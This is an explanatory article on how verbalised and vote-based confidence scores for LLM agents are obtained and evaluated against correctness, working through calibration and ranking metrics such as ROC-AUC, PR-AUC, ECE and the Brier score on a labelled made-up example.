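# Verbalised and voting-based confidence scores for LLM agents, and how they are calibrated against correctness

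## How an agent's confidence is obtained

A confidence score is a number that indicates how likely a large language model's (LLM's) output is to be right. LLMs write fluently whether or not they have the facts, so the text alone is a poor guide. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that gave a wrong answer about the lowest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica and, when asked, said it was "100% confident". Two kinds of score require only prompting the model and reading its replies. A verbalised score comes from asking the model how sure it is, and a voting-based score comes from running it several times and counting how often the answers agree. Researchers developed both for single questions and now apply them to agents, which carry out tasks of many steps.

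The score helps an operator decide whether to accept an agent's finished work, send it to a person for checking, or have the agent try again. For coding agents, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, describe accepting work automatically when the estimated chance of success is high and sending the rest to human reviewers. For decisions made before the work is finished, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, mention deferring, re-planning, asking the user and stopping.

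*Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) points out that a confidence score can identify every wrong answer without fixing any, because each retry may produce another wrong answer at extra cost. An operator can use a good score to decide which answers to distrust, but whether a retry is worthwhile also depends on how often retries succeed and how often they replace a right answer with a wrong one.

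### Agents, runs and why repeats differ

An agent is an LLM plus software, often called a harness or scaffold, that lets the model call tools such as a search engine or a command line, read the results and choose the next step. A run (often called a "trial" in evaluation guides) is one complete attempt at a task, ending in an answer or a final state. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the final state from the agent's closing message. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

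An agent often does different things when it repeats the same task. Most of this variation comes from how LLMs generate text. The model generates one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token and drawing one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, which should make repeated runs identical.

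In practice, outputs still vary, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation mainly to server load. A server processes requests in batches, whose size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different sum. That difference is enough to change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks.

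Small differences between an agent's runs can grow, because a different early search query returns different documents and every later step depends on them. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analyses 60,000 coding-agent runs and finds that runs often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens. A benchmark score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run the testers used, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, a study of question answering with search tools, Mehta (2026) found that models averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 distinct action sequences per ten runs with the same input. Mehta's tools searched a fixed set of documents. Live tools can return different results from one day to the next, so *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cautions that tests with fixed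 tool outputs may overstate consistency in real use.

It therefore makes more sense to describe an agent by its success rate on each task, perhaps 90% on one and 50% on another, than as able or unable to do the task.

### Asking the model

Verbalised confidence is a number or phrase the model generates to indicate how likely it is to be right or to succeed. In the simplest version, the designer prompts the model for an answer followed by a number from 0 to 100, and a program extracts the number and divides it by 100. Designers must also choose when to request the confidence score, and whether to request it in the same call as the answer or in a separate one.

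Kaddour and colleagues tried several times of asking on software tasks. Their estimates came from a separate agent that used the same underlying model as the agent doing the work, under different instructions:

- Before the work, the estimating agent saw the task description and could read the project's files, but could not change them or run any code.
- During the work, it saw the steps so far, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through.
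- After the work, it saw the proposed code change, already applied to the project, and estimated whether the change solved the problem. In a second version the prompt told it to hunt for bugs before giving a number.

A confidence estimate made before the work is about whether an agent like this one would succeed at the task, while an estimate made afterwards is about one particular piece of work. Confidence in a single question can also be estimated before or after answering. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models for self-consistency, describes asking the model how well it expects to do on a question before it produces any answer.

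In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) compared two ways to get a confidence score from models that write out long chains of reasoning. In the first, the model gave its answer and its confidence, on a scale of 1 to 100, in the same call. In the second, a separate call read the whole reasoning trace and returned a score. They tried three wordings of each: a plain request, a request to check the reasoning first, and one that directed attention to certainty or to hedging language. They concluded that the second method wasn't worth the extra call.

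Asking for a confidence score in the same call as the agent's reply costs almost nothing, since it adds only a few tokens. The cost of separate calls varies widely. Mehta used one extra call after each run to get a rating from 0 to 100. Kaddour and colleagues had the estimating agents explore the project themselves, so an ordinary after-the-fact review averaged 12.7 steps and $0.23 per task, and a version that looked for bugs averaged 23.4 steps and $0.52.

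*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small instruction-tuned models (3 to 9 billion parameters) output near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when minimally prompted for a percentage. If nearly every run gets a 95 or a 100, the score is little help in separating good runs from bad.

A reply may also contain no readable number, because the model leaves it out or ignores the requested format. Del and colleagues discarded malformed replies and then dropped any question left with no valid reply, which removed under 1% of their examples. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, obtained a stated confidence on only 39 of 50 graduate-level science questions, and warns that those 39 were a favourable subset, which makes the score look better than it should against methods tested on all 50. A live system can't drop such cases, so it needs a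 rule for them, such as asking once more and sending the run to a person if that fails too.

### Counting votes

The alternative is to leave the model's opinion of itself out of it. Run the agent K times on the same task and find the majority answer, meaning the answer given most often, even if by fewer than half of the runs. The vote share is then

vote share = (number of runs that gave the majority answer) ÷ K

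Many papers call this quantity self-consistency or agreement. Suppose an agent with a search tool has to find the year in which a bridge opened, and five runs come out like this:

| Run | Answer | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1931 | 90% |
| 2 | 1931 | 85% |
| 3 | 1937 | 95% |
| 4 | 1931 | 80% |
| 5 | 1929 | 70% |

The majority answer is 1931, and its vote share is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60. To get a verbalised score from the same runs, Del and colleagues average the stated confidence of only the runs that gave the majority answer, here (90 + 85 + 80) ÷ 3 = 85%, or 0.85. Nothing so far shows which of the two scores deserves more trust. It is easy to tell whether two runs agree when the answers are years, but harder when the runs end in free text or an edited database.

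The vote share can take only a few values (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 with five runs, or just 0.5 and 1 with two), so many tasks get identical scores. Sethi used a similar score, the fraction of three extra replies that reproduce a first answer. It has four possible values (0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1), and a reply that the program couldn't parse counted as not matching.

The vote share also has a minimum that depends on the number of possible answers. On a four-option multiple-choice question, at least a quarter of the runs must share an answer, so Ding, who drew 50 samples per question, puts the minimum near 1/4. Blind guessing tends to produce higher vote shares when there are few runs. With five blind guesses among four options, at least two must match, and the vote share averages about 0.50 and reaches 0.6 or more about 41% of the time. If the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, blind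 guesses will almost never agree. A vote share of 0.6 on the bridge question is therefore much better evidence that the agent isn't guessing than the same share on a multiple-choice exam.

A few runs give only a rough estimate of how often the agent would give its most common answer in the long run. Mehta gives a general bound, at 95% confidence, on the gap between the observed and the true frequency. The bound is 0.78 with three runs, which excludes almost nothing, 0.43 with ten, and 0.30 with twenty. Typical errors are smaller than these worst-case figures, but a unanimous vote across three runs still proves little on its own.

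Sampling K runs costs about K times as much as a single run. Mehta puts three runs of the search agent at $0.03 to $0.15 per task, depending on the model, which few operators would mind. In the coding experiments of Kaddour and colleagues, however, a single run could take roughly 15 minutes, so five such runs in sequence would take an hour and a quarter. Asking for a confidence score instead cost $0.23. Repeated sampling is also slow and expensive with reasoning models, because each additional sample requires another full chain of reasoning.

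Voting can use fewer tokens if sampling stops once the answers agree. Sethi tested a method that draws two answers and continues, up to four, only while agreement stays below 0.75. On school-level arithmetic problems it averaged 2.00 calls and 516 tokens per problem, against 1,304 tokens for five-sample voting and 257 for a single answer. The score is coarser, though, because most problems get only two votes.

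Repeated runs must also start from the same state. If the first run edits a shared database, the second run is a different task, and an agent that sends real emails can't sensibly send them five times. To use voting on tasks like these, the operator needs a copy of the environment that can be reset.

### Scores that need access to the model's internals

Another score comes from the probabilities that the model assigned to its own tokens, if the provider exposes them. Sethi averaged the logarithms of these probabilities over the answer, which required no further calls. Lin and colleagues note that probability spread over several wordings of the same answer can look like doubt about the fact. For example, "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" mean the same thing but are different strings of tokens.

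P(True) is the probability a model assigns to the word "true" when it is shown its own answer and asked whether that answer is true. The operator reads this from the model's token probabilities, not from its written reply, which avoids the trouble of parsing stated confidence. Ding had a P(True) value for all 50 questions in the set where stated confidence was readable for 39. Many commercial services don't expose token probabilities, though, which is a large part of the appeal of stated confidence and voting.

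### What counts as correct

To test any of these scores, researchers compare it with a yes-or-no label, based on ground truth, for whether the answer or run was correct. If the agent repeats a task, they can label a single run or the majority answer. They can also compare the score with the share of runs that succeeded instead of using a yes-or-no label.

If the bridge opened in 1937, only run 3 was correct, with a stated confidence of 95%. The majority answer was wrong, and the share of correct runs was 0.2. If the bridge opened in 1931, the majority answer was right, and the share of correct runs was 0.6, the same as the vote share. The two shares are always equal when the majority is right, because the runs that agree with the majority are then the correct runs. When the majority is wrong, the share of correct runs is at most one minus the vote share.

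Ding computed vote shares for several OpenAI models and measured their rank correlation with both the majority label and the share of correct samples (1 means the two put the questions in the same order, 0 means no relation). How good the score looks depends on which comparison is used. For the small model GPT-4.1 nano on the science questions, the correlation was 0.21 with the majority label and 0.12 with the share of correct samples, and the second figure was statistically indistinguishable from zero. For GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step reasoning, the correlation was 0.38 with the majority label and 0.54 with the share of correct samples.

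The correctness label should match what the operator will use. Ding treats the majority label as primary because a system that votes returns the majority answer. If the agent runs once and its output is used, the label should be for that run. An estimate made before the work starts is best compared with the share of runs that succeed, as *Position* proposes for questions. If the agent succeeds on a task half the time, a forecast of 50% is exactly right, but the label from any single run will be 0 or 1, so it takes many runs of that task, or many such tasks, to show that the forecast was good.

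### Ranking runs and matching frequencies

A confidence score can be judged separately on its discrimination and its calibration. Discrimination is how well the score ranks correct runs above incorrect ones, regardless of its numerical scale. Calibration is how closely the score matches the observed frequency of correct runs. If a score is well calibrated, about 80% of the runs scored 80% are correct. The next section defines the metrics for each.

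Suppose two agents each complete 100 runs and get 50 right. The first states 99% confidence on every correct run and 95% on every incorrect one. Its scores separate correct runs from incorrect ones perfectly, but they are badly calibrated because none of the runs scored at 95% are correct. The second agent states 50% on every run, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify the incorrect ones. Lin and colleagues make the same point about any constant score set to the base rate, the fraction of all scored runs that are correct.

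Del and colleagues measured only discrimination, reasoning that stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and vote shares are coarse. Discrimination is enough for some uses. A reviewer with time to check 50 of the 100 runs needs only the ranking, and would catch every failure using the first agent's scores.

If accepting a bad run costs ten times as much as a review, the fixed threshold for accepting a run without review should be a 90% chance of success. The first agent's raw scores are all above this threshold, so all 100 of its runs are accepted, including the 50 failures, while the second agent's scores are all below it, so all 100 runs go to review. After checking a few dozen of the first agent's runs, a reviewer can see that a score of 95% means failure and easily correct the scores. Correction can't separate the second agent's successes from its failures, because every run has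 the same score.

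## Measuring a score when nine runs in ten are correct

If an agent is usually right, a confidence score that never flags an error can look good on several common metrics. This section works through those metrics on one made-up dataset. An agent attempts each of 200 tasks five times, and its majority answer is correct on 180 tasks, so the base rate of correct answers is 0.90. Each majority answer has two scores, its vote share and a verbalised confidence that the model states in one further call.

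| Score | Value | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Fraction correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalised | 95% | 150 | 12 | 0.926 |
| | 85% | 24 | 4 | 0.857 |
| | 70% | 6 | 4 | 0.600 |
| Vote share | 5/5 | 144 | 7 | 0.954 |
| | 4/5 | 24 | 5 | 0.828 |
| | 3/5 | 12 | 8 | 0.600 |

### Accuracy, coverage and risk

Suppose an operator accepts some answers and rejects the rest. Each decision is a prediction about whether the answer is correct, and the accuracy of the decisions is

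accuracy = (correct answers accepted + wrong answers rejected) ÷ all answers

Accepting every answer gives an accuracy of 180 ÷ 200 = 90%. Rejecting the 3/5 group keeps 168 correct answers and removes 8 wrong ones. Counting both as correct decisions gives an accuracy of 176 ÷ 200 = 88%. Accuracy falls even though the operator now accepts 12 errors instead of 20.

Accuracy falls because it counts a needless rejection as heavily as an accepted error. Rejecting a group raises accuracy only if more than half of the group is wrong, and even the two worst groups in the table are 60% correct. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) gives an extreme example in which 5% of medical notes document a condition, so a model that always answers "negative" is 95% accurate but misses every patient who has it.

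Coverage and risk keep the two effects apart:

coverage = answers accepted ÷ all answers

risk = wrong answers accepted ÷ answers accepted

| Rule | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | 10.0% |
| Accept stated confidence of 85% or more | 95% | 8.4% |
| Accept stated confidence of 95% only | 81% | 7.4% |
| Accept vote share of 4/5 or more | 90% | 6.7% |
| Accept vote share of 5/5 only | 75.5% | 4.6% |

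In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) note that operators usually fix a maximum risk and look for the highest coverage within it. With a maximum risk of 5%, an operator using the vote share can accept 75.5% of the answers without review, but no threshold on the verbalised score meets the limit. Answers with the same score must be accepted or rejected together, so neither score allows a coverage of 70%, for example.

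Weighing accepted errors against reviews can show which rule is best. If one accepted error is as bad as ten reviews, accepting everything is equivalent to 200 reviews, the same as reviewing everything. Accepting only unanimous answers leads to 49 reviews and 7 accepted errors, which is equivalent to 119 reviews. The best rule using the verbalised score is equivalent to 158. These figures leave out the extra runs that voting needs.

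### Counting pairs: ROC-AUC

Coverage and risk describe one threshold at a time, while ROC-AUC summarises the whole ranking. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half.

ROC-AUC = (pairs with the correct answer higher + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

The example has 180 × 20 = 3,600 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. With the vote share, each of the 144 correct answers at 5/5 scores higher than the 13 wrong answers below it, giving 1,872 pairs. Each of the 24 correct answers at 4/5 scores higher than the 8 wrong answers at 3/5, adding 192. Another 144 × 7 + 24 × 5 + 12 × 8 = 1,224 pairs are tied.

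| Score | Correct answer higher | Tied | Wrong answer higher | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalised | 1,296 | 1,920 | 384 | (1,296 + 960) ÷ 3,600 = 0.627 |
| Vote share | 2,064 | 1,224 | 312 | (2,064 + 612) ÷ 3,600 = 0.743 |

A random score gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Much of the gap between the two confidence scores comes from ties. The verbalised score is the same for both answers in 53% of the pairs, mostly because 12 of the 20 wrong answers have the same 95% confidence as 150 correct ones.

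The name comes from the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. One class is called "positive", meaning the class the score is meant to find. For every threshold, the curve plots the fraction of positives flagged (the true positive rate) against the fraction of negatives flagged by mistake (the false positive rate). Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained to radiologists that the area under this curve equals the result of the pair count. Switching the positive class from "correct" to "wrong" leaves the area unchanged, provided the direction of the score is reversed too.

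A score can have a good ROC-AUC without distinguishing between answers to the same question. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100,000 questions of random difficulty, with ten answers each. A score equal to the question's chance of a correct answer, and therefore identical for all ten answers, reached a ROC-AUC of 0.83. Such a score would help decide which tasks to give an agent, but it couldn't help choose between two attempts at the same task.

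### Precision and recall, from both sides

Precision and recall describe the answers that a rule flags as belonging to the positive class:

precision = flagged answers in the positive class ÷ all flagged answers

recall = flagged answers in the positive class ÷ all answers in the positive class

If "wrong" is the positive class and the operator flags the 3/5 group, precision is 8 ÷ 20 = 0.40, because 8 of the group's 20 answers are wrong. Recall is also 0.40, because the total number of wrong answers across all groups happens to be 20. Flagging the 4/5 group as well raises recall to 13 ÷ 20 = 0.65 and lowers precision to 13 ÷ 49 = 0.265.

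PR-AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve, combines these pairs of values. A common way to compute it is average precision, for which *A Calibrated Reflection Approach for Enhancing Confidence Estimation in LLMs* (2026) gives the formula

average precision = sum over thresholds of (recall − previous recall) × precision

With "wrong" as the positive class, the average precision of the vote share is (0.40 × 0.40) + (0.25 × 0.265) + (0.35 × 0.10) = 0.261. The last term covers the seven wrong answers with unanimous votes, which the operator finds only by flagging every answer. Software that joins the points of the precision-recall curve with straight lines can give quite different values when many scores are tied, a problem covered in a later section.

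The same calculation with "correct" as the positive class gives much larger numbers:

| Positive class | Random score | Verbalised | Vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.90 | 0.924 | 0.947 |
| Wrong | 0.10 | 0.182 | 0.261 |

With "correct" as the positive class, a random score already gets 0.90, because nine answers in ten are correct whichever ones the rule selects. Only 0.10 separates random from perfect, so both scores look excellent and the vote share's lead of 0.024 can look trivial. With "wrong" as the positive class, the lead is 0.079, and the vote share's value is 43% higher than the verbalised score's.

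The second row also shows that neither score is very good at finding errors, which is not apparent from the value of 0.947. To catch 13 of the 20 errors using the vote share, a reviewer has to read 49 answers, 36 of which are correct.

*STEP* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports PR-AUC for real models both with correct answers as the positive class and with errors as the positive class. Its method reads the probability that a model assigns to its eventual answer after each reasoning step, then averages these probabilities with more weight on the later steps. On a reading-comprehension test with the small model Qwen2.5-7B, the paper compares this average with a weak score based on how spread out the model's output probabilities were. With correct answers as the positive class, PR-AUC rose from 91.0% for the weak score to 97.5% for the weighted average. With errors as the positive class,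 it rose from 12.0% to 46.5%. ROC-AUC rose from 55.4% to 84.2%, which confirms that the improvement was large, though a reader who saw only the PR-AUC for correct answers would probably have missed it.

Some researchers adjust PR-AUC for the baseline. Sun and colleagues subtract the positive rate and divide by one minus that rate, so that 0 is random and 1 is perfect. In the example, this gives 0.24 (verbalised) and 0.47 (votes) with "correct" as the positive class, and 0.09 and 0.18 with "wrong". *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), a study of tool-calling errors, instead divides PR-AUC by the error rate. For errors in the example, this would give 1.8 (verbalised) and 2.6 (votes), where 1 is random. Both adjustments prevent a high base rate from making a score look good, but the adjusted values still depend on the choice of positive class.

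### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

All the metrics so far would be the same if 95%, 85% and 70% became 3, 2 and 1. Calibration metrics use the numerical values. For the expected calibration error (ECE), sort the answers into groups with similar scores, and compare each group's average score with its fraction correct:

ECE = sum over groups of (group size ÷ all answers) × |fraction correct − average score|

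*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) applies this formula to whole agent runs. In the example, each score value can be its own group. If the scores were perfectly calibrated, 153.9 of the 162 answers at 95% would be correct. The actual number is 150, a difference of 3.9. The differences in the other two groups are 0.2 and 1.0, so the ECE is 5.1 ÷ 200 ≈ 0.026. For the vote share, the differences are 7, 0.8 and 0, so the ECE is 7.8 ÷ 200 = 0.039.

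So the score that ranks answers better is less well calibrated. Nearly all of the vote share's calibration error comes from the unanimous group, where a score of 1.0 implies that every answer is correct, but seven are wrong.

ECE also gives a perfect result to a constant score set to the base rate, though such a score is useless for finding errors. At a base rate of 0.90, a constant score of 90% has an ECE of 0, which is better than almost any score that varies between answers, but its ROC-AUC is 0.5. Xia and colleagues note that ECE is not a proper scoring rule (a metric whose expected value is best only when the score equals the true probability).

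ECE also depends on how the scores are grouped. Some researchers divide the scale into equal intervals, and others put an equal number of scores in each group. Within a wide group, scores that are too high can cancel scores that are too low. Putting all the scores in the example into one group lowers the verbalised ECE from 0.0255 to 0.0235 and the vote-share ECE from 0.039 to 0.031.

The Brier score needs no groups:

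Brier score = average of (score − label)², where the label is 1 for correct and 0 for wrong

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each answer's confidence score and its outcome, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. An answer scored at 95% has a penalty of 0.95² = 0.9025 if it is wrong and 0.05² = 0.0025 if it is correct. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the expected penalty is smallest when the confidence score equals the true probability of being correct. For an answer with score c and true probability p, the expected penalty is (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

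The results are 0.086 for the verbalised score, 0.080 for the vote share and 0.090 for the constant. The vote share now comes out ahead, because the Brier score depends on discrimination as well as calibration. For scores with a few fixed values, the total splits into three parts:

Brier score = base rate × (1 − base rate) − separation + miscalibration

Separation is the average squared distance between a group's fraction correct and the base rate, weighted by group size. Miscalibration is the average squared distance between a group's score and its fraction correct, weighted the same way. The first part is 0.090 for any score on these answers. The sum is 0.090 − 0.0053 + 0.0010 for the verbalised score and 0.090 − 0.0119 + 0.0017 for the vote share. The vote share has slightly more miscalibration but over twice the separation, so its sum is lower, which is better.

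When nine runs in ten are correct, the fair baseline for a Brier score is a constant 90%, which gets 0.090. The vote share gets 0.080, an improvement of 11%, and the verbalised score improves on the baseline by 5%. A score of 0.080 may look more impressive beside a constant 50%, which gets 0.25 on any dataset.

| Metric | Verbalised | Vote share | Constant 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC | 0.627 | 0.743 | 0.500 |
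| Average precision, "correct" positive | 0.924 | 0.947 | 0.900 |
| Average precision, "wrong" positive | 0.182 | 0.261 | 0.100 |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.026 | 0.039 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.086 | 0.080 | 0.090 |

### When the error rate changes

Suppose the agent moves to harder work and gets 80 of 200 tasks wrong, an error rate of 40% instead of 10%. If vote shares are distributed as before among wrong answers and among correct ones, the 3/5 group still contains 40% of the wrong answers and 6.7% of the correct ones, which is now 32 wrong answers and 8 correct ones.

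| Vote share | 10% errors | 40% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of the 3/5 flag | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Recall of the 3/5 flag | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Average precision, "wrong" positive | 0.261 | 0.631 |
| ROC-AUC | 0.743 | 0.743 |
| Accuracy when accepting everything | 90% | 60% |
| Accuracy when rejecting the 3/5 group | 88% | 72% |
| ECE | 0.039 | 0.284 |

The flag's precision doubles because there are more errors to find and fewer correct answers to flag by mistake, although the score separates correct answers from errors no better than before. If errors fell to 1%, the same flag's precision would be about 0.06, and a reviewer would read roughly 17 flagged answers for each error found. ROC-AUC does not change because it compares one correct answer with one error at a time, regardless of how many there are of each.

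Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, simulated the effect of class imbalance. They kept 1,000 positives and raised the number of negatives from 1,000 to 10,000. The ROC curve did not change, but precision at one threshold fell from about 75% to about 25%, because true positives stayed at 500 while false alarms rose from 160 to 1,600.

ROC-AUC is therefore the safer metric for comparing scores across agents that fail at different rates, and *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* recommends it for that reason. The operator of one agent still needs the precision at that agent's error rate, because it determines how many flagged runs someone must review to find each failure. Harder tasks are also likely to change the distribution of scores among correct runs and among failed runs, and then ROC-AUC will change too.

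On the harder tasks, ECE worsened from 0.039 to 0.284. A unanimous vote still has a score of 1.0, but only 77% of unanimous answers are correct, so good calibration on one set of tasks does not guarantee good calibration on a harder set.

### How much twenty errors can prove

The example has 200 tasks, but the precision of its ROC-AUC depends almost entirely on the 20 wrong answers. ROC-AUC is the average, over the wrong answers, of the fraction of correct answers that score higher, counting ties as half. For the vote share, this fraction is 0.40 for the seven wrong answers at 5/5, 0.867 for the five at 4/5, and 0.967 for the eight at 3/5. These 20 fractions have a standard deviation of 0.26, so their average has a standard error of 0.26 ÷ √20, or about 0.058. Allowing for chance in the sample of correct answers raises it only to 0.060. For the verbalised score, the standard error is 0.061.

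Hanley and McNeil give a formula that needs no individual scores if the analyst uses two approximations:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] ÷ (m × n)

Here A is the ROC-AUC, m is the number of correct answers and n is the number of wrong ones. Q₁ is the chance that two random correct answers both outrank one random wrong answer, approximately A ÷ (2 − A). Q₂ is the chance that one random correct answer outranks two random wrong ones, approximately 2A² ÷ (1 + A). The formula gives 0.061 for the verbalised score and 0.049 for the vote share. It assumes no tied scores, so the direct calculation is more trustworthy here. In Hanley and McNeil's example, a radiologist rated 109 brain scans, 51 of them abnormal. The standard error was 0.032, about half as large as here despite the smaller sample, partly because the classes were nearly equal in size and the ROC-AUC was higher,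 at 0.893.

An approximate 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus two standard errors, which gives 0.51 to 0.75 for the verbalised score and 0.63 to 0.86 for votes. The first interval barely excludes 0.5, the ROC-AUC of random guessing. Studies of real agents have similar uncertainty. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) tested scores on tool-using agents. Their 95% intervals extended a median of 0.10 either side of the ROC-AUC, even where at least 20 runs were correct and at least 20 were incorrect.

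Adding thousands of correct answers to the example would barely reduce the standard error, which could not fall below about 0.058 without more wrong answers. Narrowing the vote share's interval to ±0.05 would take about 110 wrong answers, or 1,100 tasks at the present error rate.

Overlapping intervals don't settle whether votes beat verbalised confidence. The difference in ROC-AUC is 0.117. If the scores came from two separate sets of answers, its standard error would be about 0.085, and a difference this large could plausibly be due to chance. But both scores rate the same answers, so the two AUC estimates may share some of their error. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) shows how to use the correlation between two areas from the same cases to reduce the standard error of their difference. The calculation needs both scores for each answer,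 but the table gives only totals.

### The dispute over ROC-AUC and PR-AUC

Researchers disagree about whether to use the area under the ROC curve or the precision–recall curve when one class is rare. The argument for precision–recall often starts with *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006). On a cancer-detection dataset with far more negatives than positives, the paper's ROC curves looked close to ideal, while its precision–recall curves showed plenty of room for improvement. The false positive rate divides false alarms by the number of negatives, so it can be low even when there are many false alarms. In the 200-task example, flagging the 3/5 group has a false positive rate of 6.7%, yet 60% of the flagged answers are correct.

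The ranking with the higher ROC-AUC can also have the lower PR-AUC. Davis and Goadrich constructed two rankings of 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. The first put over half of the positives near the very top and had a ROC-AUC of 0.813 and a PR-AUC of 0.514. The second had a higher ROC-AUC, 0.875, but a PR-AUC of only 0.038. A reviewer who can check only a few dozen cases would much prefer the first.

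Such reversals can happen only if the curves cross. Davis and Goadrich proved that if one curve is never below another in the ROC plot, the same holds in the precision–recall plot, and vice versa. In the 200-task example, the vote share's ROC curve is never below the verbalised score's, so the vote share has the larger area in both plots.

When Saito and Rehmsmeier re-tested software that searches for microRNA genes, ROC-AUC and PR-AUC ranked two of the tools in opposite order. The test set had 111 real genes and 13,444 other candidates. The tool with the highest ROC-AUC, 0.886, had a PR-AUC of 0.054, while another had a ROC-AUC of 0.772 and a PR-AUC of 0.106. Saito and Rehmsmeier concluded that precision–recall plots are more informative than ROC plots for imbalanced data.

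McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general rule that PR-AUC is better whenever classes are imbalanced. They rewrote both areas in the same form:

ROC-AUC = 1 − average of F(t)

PR-AUC = 1 − (1 − p) × average of [F(t) ÷ S(t)]

The averages run over the scores t of the positive cases. F(t) is the fraction of negatives that score above t, S(t) is the fraction of all cases that score above t, and p is the fraction of cases that are positive. The formulas differ only in the fixed factor for the base rate and the division by S(t). Near the top of the ranking S(t) is small, so negatives there count for more in PR-AUC.

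Suppose, for example, that ten answers are ranked from most to least suspicious and the wrong ones are second and tenth. ROC-AUC is then 7 ÷ 16 = 0.44, and average precision for errors is (1/2 + 2/10) ÷ 2 = 0.35. Moving the second answer to the top raises ROC-AUC to 0.50 and average precision to 0.60. Moving the tenth answer up to ninth instead also raises ROC-AUC to 0.50, but raises average precision only to 0.36.

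On this view, the choice between PR-AUC and ROC-AUC depends on where in the ranking mistakes matter most, not on class imbalance. McDermott and colleagues recommend PR-AUC when false alarms are a serious problem and only the top of the list gets attention, as when chemists choose a few molecules for expensive trials. They recommend ROC-AUC for general comparisons with no particular use in mind, and for screening, where the main danger is missing a case that was ranked low.

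They also warn that PR-AUC can favour groups with more positives. In simulations with one group at a 5% positive rate and another at 1%, choosing improvements by PR-AUC mainly helped the ranking within the 5% group, and in one version made the ranking within the 1% group worse. On a benchmark that mixes easy and hard families of agent tasks, PR-AUC could similarly favour scores that work on the families where agents fail most.

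McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claimed PR-AUC was superior on imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited no source for the claim. The rest most often cited Davis and Goadrich, who had argued that the curve was more informative but not that the area under it was a better way to choose between models. McDermott and colleagues also respond to the complaint that ROC-AUC looks too high on imbalanced data. They argue that a metric for comparing models needs to reward the right improvements, and that it can do this even when its values are high.

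*Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) still calls ROC-AUC deceptive under severe imbalance and prefers precision–recall, while *Peeking Inside LLMs* (2026) chooses ROC-AUC for its robustness to imbalance. The two measures often rank the scores in much the same order. Across the combinations of model and dataset that Bouchard and Chauhan tested, the median rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.94.

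McDermott and colleagues make the stronger case on how to choose between scores, since their result follows directly from the definitions. But their opponents are right that an operator can't judge from ROC-AUC alone how much review work flagging will create. An operator who will review only the most suspicious 5% of an agent's answers should look at precision in that 5%, with "wrong" as the positive class, while one who must catch nearly every error should look at how many answers they would have to review to do it.

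Much of this literature also assumes that the positive class is the rare one, whereas papers on LLM confidence often make the common class positive. *Grounded or Guessing?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) treats correct answers as positive and reports an average PR-AUC of 87.5% for its best method on models that answer questions about images. When an agent is right nine times in ten, PR-AUC calculated this way can be high even if the confidence score is poor at identifying errors, though it may be useful in other settings.

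### What to report

The most useful result to publish is a table of correct and wrong answers at each score value, like the one at the start of this section. Readers can use it to calculate every metric in this section, including any the researchers left out. If the score has too many values for a table, researchers should at least report the total numbers of correct and wrong answers, because "200 tasks" could include 100 errors or 5. They should report PR-AUC with its positive class and the base rate, and ECE and Brier scores with the results for a constant score at the base rate.

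Each metric also needs a confidence interval, which should be calculated with tasks as the independent units. A common method is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a random sample of tasks, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the metric to see how much it varies. If an agent ran ten times on each task, or stated its confidence at 30 steps of each run, all of a task's scores should be drawn together. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) resamples whole tasks for its live experiments but individual steps for its offline results, and it warns that the offline intervals are too narrow because every step of a run has the same label.

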